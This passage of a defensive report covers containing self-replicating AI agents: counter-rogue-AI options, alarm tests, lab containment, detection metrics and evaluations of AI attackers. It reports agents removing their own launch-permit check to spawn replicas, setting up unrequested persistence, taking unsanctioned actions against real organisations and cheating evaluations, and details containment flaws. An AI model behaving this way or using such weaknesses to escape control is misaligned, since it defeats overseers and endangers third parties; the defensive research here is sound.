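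METR's argument applies only partly to a worm. Agents that rent machines leave payment and customer records, which cloud providers and police can trace. A worm leaves no such records, but nearly every machine it occupies has an owner with the authority and a reason to disconnect it. Machines whose owners don't notice or don't care are harder to deal with, and Conficker also survived longest on machines like these. The argument is therefore more persuasive about removing every copy than about keeping the number of copies small.

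In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three measures the United States could take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. He has serious doubts about each.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A strong pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, but buildings weaken it, and metal siding alone can reduce the field tenfold. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attack might harm people's ability to respond more than it harms the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake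 it for a first strike.

A second option is to shut down the internet by interfering with its routing or naming systems, or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This could slow an AI's spread and disrupt its coordination. But the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner, so Vermeer expects that a shutdown would probably be incomplete. It would also severely disrupt essential services.

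The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, since nobody knows whether such programs would work or stay under human control. Welchia, the worm released against Blaster, is a small-scale example of the risk.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as segmenting networks or cutting power to data centres, which are far more proportionate to an agent like the Toronto worm. Even after a successful internet shutdown, a full replica could keep attacking machines on the same office network, and the people trying to remove it would lose their usual means of sharing findings.

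## Testing whether the defence works

An organisation can test most of its alarms without running an agent, because ordinary programs can imitate the signs that an agent leaves.

| What an agent does | Harmless imitation | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scans for targets | Contact 50 unused addresses from an office PC | The scan alarm names that PC |
| Receives model weights | Copy 14 GB of random data between two office PCs | An alarm sounds before the copy finishes |
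| Runs a model | Run a small approved model on a PC that should have none | Endpoint software reports the file, process or load |
| Queries an inference host | Query that model from a second PC for an hour | A network sensor flags the pair |
| Tries stolen passwords | Log in with a planted credential | The alarm identifies where the credential was stored |

These tests may reveal ordinary faults, such as a sensor that nobody reconnected after an office move. The network's owner should approve the tests, and someone on duty should know about them so that nobody shuts down an essential service by mistake. The imitations do the same thing every time, so testing a defence against an attacker that changes its approach after a failure requires a real agent confined to a laboratory.

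### Keeping a live agent inside the laboratory

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which AISI gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, though AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The first action came on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July after detecting data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

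The Toronto worm also needed to download software, but Guan and colleagues gave it only an imitation of the internet. The containment ran on the physical servers that hosted the virtual machines, out of the worm's reach, and had four layers:

- The default-deny firewall allowed only traffic within one copy of the test network, web requests, and a few laboratory services such as the shared model.
- A cache of approved files answered the web requests. A request for anything else returned an ordinary error.
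- The servers themselves could not open connections to the internet, in case one of the other layers failed.
- Each agent needed a launch permit from a service that checked whether the request came from inside the test network. An agent that someone started by accident on a laptop would get no permit and would stop.

A monitoring program checked the containment rules continuously, and the service issued no permits if a rule was missing.

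The permit protects against accidents but not against an agent that edits its own code. Part of the permit check ran inside the agent, and on two operating systems it misclassified new replicas as outside the laboratory. Several times, the parent agent found the check, removed it and launched a replica, though the network layers still contained the replica.

The team also found that one firewall rule accepted a message's stated source address without verifying it. At worst, this let the worm send one-way messages to a few laboratory services. Guan and colleagues recommend that outside experts review a laboratory's containment separately from its research, which seems sensible given that the team found this fault only after the experiments.

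### Probing machines directly

Because the Toronto replicas could alter their own logs, the team also checked every machine directly. After each run, a script logged in with credentials the team had set up in advance and looked for signs of the agent, including traces of copies that had since stopped. A second program tried to connect from outside through the worm's own remote-access channel. The published results include only infections that appeared in both the logs and these checks.

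Testing a defence requires comparing its alarms with the same independent list. Without that list, an infected machine that raised no alarm looks clean.

Testers should repeat the probes after the clean-up, because a single probe just afterwards could miss a replica that restarts later. In two runs, the Toronto agent set up the machine to restart its replica, though nobody had instructed it to. In one of those runs, a scheduled task brought the replica back after someone had stopped it.

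Testers should also check how the agent got in. AISI has found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If an agent gets in through a flaw in the test software, the test reveals little about the defence.

### What to measure

Five measurements show whether a defence can contain a worm.

- **Time to first alarm** runs from the launch of the first copy to the first alarm that leads someone to act. OpenAI's monitoring flagged its agents' scanning two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue, so that alarm would not count.
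- **Infected machines at the first alarm** is the number that the probes find, including machines that nobody suspects yet.
- **False alarms per week** has to come from the organisation's real network, because a laboratory has little ordinary activity. The detectors can run there for several weeks without blocking anything.
- **Time to isolation** runs from a machine's infection to its disconnection.
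- **Change in infections** is the number of infected machines at regular intervals after the response begins. If it doesn't fall, the response is too slow or is missing copies.

Suppose a test lasts 168 hours and the first alarm sounds at hour 52, when four machines are infected.

| Machine | Infected at hour | Isolated at hour | Hours infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 56 | 26 |
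| C | 44 | 58 | 14 |
| D | 50 | 57 | 7 |
| E | 55 | Never | At least 113 |

The team might report that it isolated machines A to D in an average of about six hours, counted from the alarm. Counted from infection, the average is 27 hours. The worm grew from one machine to four in 50 hours, so it doubled about every 25 hours. At that rate, containment requires an average below 36 hours from infection. The average for A to D is below that limit, but the probes also find machine E, which raises the average to at least 44 hours. The worm can start spreading again from E.

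IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a test in which a single team of human testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time. One organisation's security team caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other's never responded, because thousands of false alarms hid the real ones.

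Even so, the testers took over the entire Windows domain, the system that controls logins, at both organisations. Quickly isolating the machines a team knows about is therefore not enough to show that a defence works.

### Reading a small number of runs

A detector that catches the worm in every run may still have a substantial miss rate. If it misses a share m of outbreaks, its chance of missing none in n independent runs is (1 − m)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

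m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The Toronto team did 15 runs. A detector that missed nothing in those runs could still have a true miss rate as high as about 20%.

| Runs with no miss | Quick estimate, 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 15 | 20% | 18% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

With one miss in 15 runs, the exact limit rises to about 28%.

Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes about 60 runs without a miss. If each run lasts seven days, the runs would take more than a year one after another, or four weeks on 15 copies of the network in parallel.

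Counting replicas instead of runs overstates the sample size. Fifteen runs with 20 replicas each are not 300 independent tests, because the replicas share a model, a harness and a network, and a detector that misses one will probably miss others like it. For the same reason, even 300 runs with one worm are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a worm with a different harness.

The rule also applies to false alarms. After four weeks without one, the true average could still be as high as 3/4 of a false alarm per week, or about one every nine days.

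### AI attackers against defended networks

Nobody has published a test of a self-propagating AI agent against active defenders, so no detection rate exists for one. The closest evidence comes from tests of AI attackers that don't copy themselves, and most of those tests had no active defenders.

Many tests grew out of hacking competitions, which represent defensive monitoring poorly, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. AISI has since built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The range had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity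 Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

At the time, AISI planned to add active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has only some of these defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated endpoint protection, but no security team and no human or AI response to alerts. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

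The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. A security team that needed more than 15.4 hours to notice and stop GPT-6.2 Astra would have been too late in at least half of its successful runs. The test doesn't show whether a team would have needed that long. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and a Windows feature that protects credentials was off.

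A worm can't carry either of these commercial models. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest advances.

Models may be improving faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. The challenges were short and separate, so the scores don't measure the chance of evading a real security team. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is consistent with the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" can describe very different systems.

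*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller AISI test that does include a detection result. Staff let agents attack a separate copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same monitoring as the original but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't give the share of actions flagged or the time to the first alarm.

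This is weak evidence about either type of product in general, but a good reason for an organisation to test its own. Testing on a copy of the real system also avoids much of the work of building an artificial network.

The most realistic setting was a university network with about 8,000 machines, where Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professional testers in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The better version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and outscored nine of the ten professionals. But the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The defences therefore detected some of the activity, and the scores show only what participants could do when nobody stopped them. A similar study could measure detection by recording how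 many actions staff had to approve and when the first one occurred.

Lin and colleagues had a person watch each agent in real time, ready to stop it by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. Any of these would have been enough, because the agents attacked from a single machine. A worm would have to be stopped on every machine it had reached, so a live network is the wrong place to test one.

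The most precise results come from tests of automated defenders. When the decoy system by Roh and colleagues protected the real application, ARTEX compromised it in none of 20 new tasks. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate on similar tasks could still be about 15%. The tests covered single web applications facing one attacker at a time, so they do not show how many machines a worm would infect before an alarm is raised.

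### An exercise without a laboratory

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an outbreak talk through an invented one. The exercise lasts about three hours and needs a room and a facilitator. The group should include someone who runs the network, a manager who can approve an outage and whoever would contact outsiders. They bring the real machine inventory, network map and contact list, and they may use only tools the organisation already has.

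Each round represents a day. The facilitator announces an event, doubles the number of infected machines, and subtracts those the group can disconnect that day. A machine counts as disconnected only if the group names the person who would disconnect it and the tool they would use. If the group can disconnect five machines a day, an outbreak of four shrinks to three, then one, then none, while an outbreak of six grows to seven, then nine, then 13.

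| Round | Event | What the group has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On Saturday night, an alarm reports a laptop scanning the network. The same alarm was false nine times this month. | Who checks it before Monday? |
| 2 | Two office PCs are exchanging what looks like inference traffic. | Who can cut off their segment, and what else would stop working? |
| 3 | One administrator account has logged in to 30 machines. | Who changes the password, and from which clean machine? |
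| 4 | Some infected machines are querying a rented server abroad. | Whom does the group call, and which details does it give them? |
| 5 | A cleaned machine is infected again, because a scheduled task restarted the agent. | Which other machines passed the same check? |
| 6 | Nothing has happened for two days, and management wants to reconnect everything. | What evidence would be enough? |

After the last round, the facilitator reveals that an infected laptop was at an employee's home all week. If the group reconnected the network without accounting for every machine on the inventory, the outbreak starts again.

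An observer records when the group first decided to isolate something, how many machines were infected by then, and every question nobody had the authority or knowledge to answer. Each of those questions needs a named person to answer it and a deadline before the next exercise.

The group probably underestimates how long it takes to act, so the organisation should also time a real disconnection. Someone calls the engineer on duty at three in the morning and asks them to isolate a harmless test laptop, then checks from another machine that the laptop is unreachable. If this takes 50 minutes, the next exercise should use that figure.
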